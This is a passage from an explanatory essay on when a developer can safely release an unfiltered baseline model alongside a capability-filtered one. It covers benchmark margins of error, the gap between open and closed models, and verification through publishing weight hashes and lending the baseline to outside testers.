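A developer can also keep the baseline private until open models overtake it. Publishing it should then add almost no danger, and anyone could examine both models. The Decoder cites an earlier estimate by the UK institute that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that gap held for the subject in question, the wait could be fairly short.

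Progress on general benchmarks doesn't reliably show when a baseline is safe to release. The Decoder describes K3 as strong on general benchmarks, yet K3's ExploitBench score was less than half that of the leading US models. A developer that released a baseline as good at hacking as those models because K3 had caught up in general ability would have released it too soon.

A safer rule would require open models to outperform the baseline on every hazardous ability it has, by more than the test's margin of error. On a test like the 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, an open model would need a lead of about four points for 95% confidence that it is really ahead. Under this rule, the baseline could stay private indefinitely if developers of open models all filtered out the same subject.

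The evidence also comes late. By the time outsiders can test the pair, people may have used the treated model for a year, and other developers may already have copied a filter that does little. The developer might lose interest or decide not to publish a comparison that has become embarrassing.

Lending the baseline to testers first would reduce the delay, and the later release would let the public check the testers' work. When the testers receive the baseline, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could also deposit a copy with an independent organization, with a written condition for release. After the release, anyone could confirm that the file matches the hash and rerun the tests that are safe to make public. If the baseline scored 20 points lower than the testers reported, outsiders would know the original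 comparison was wrong.
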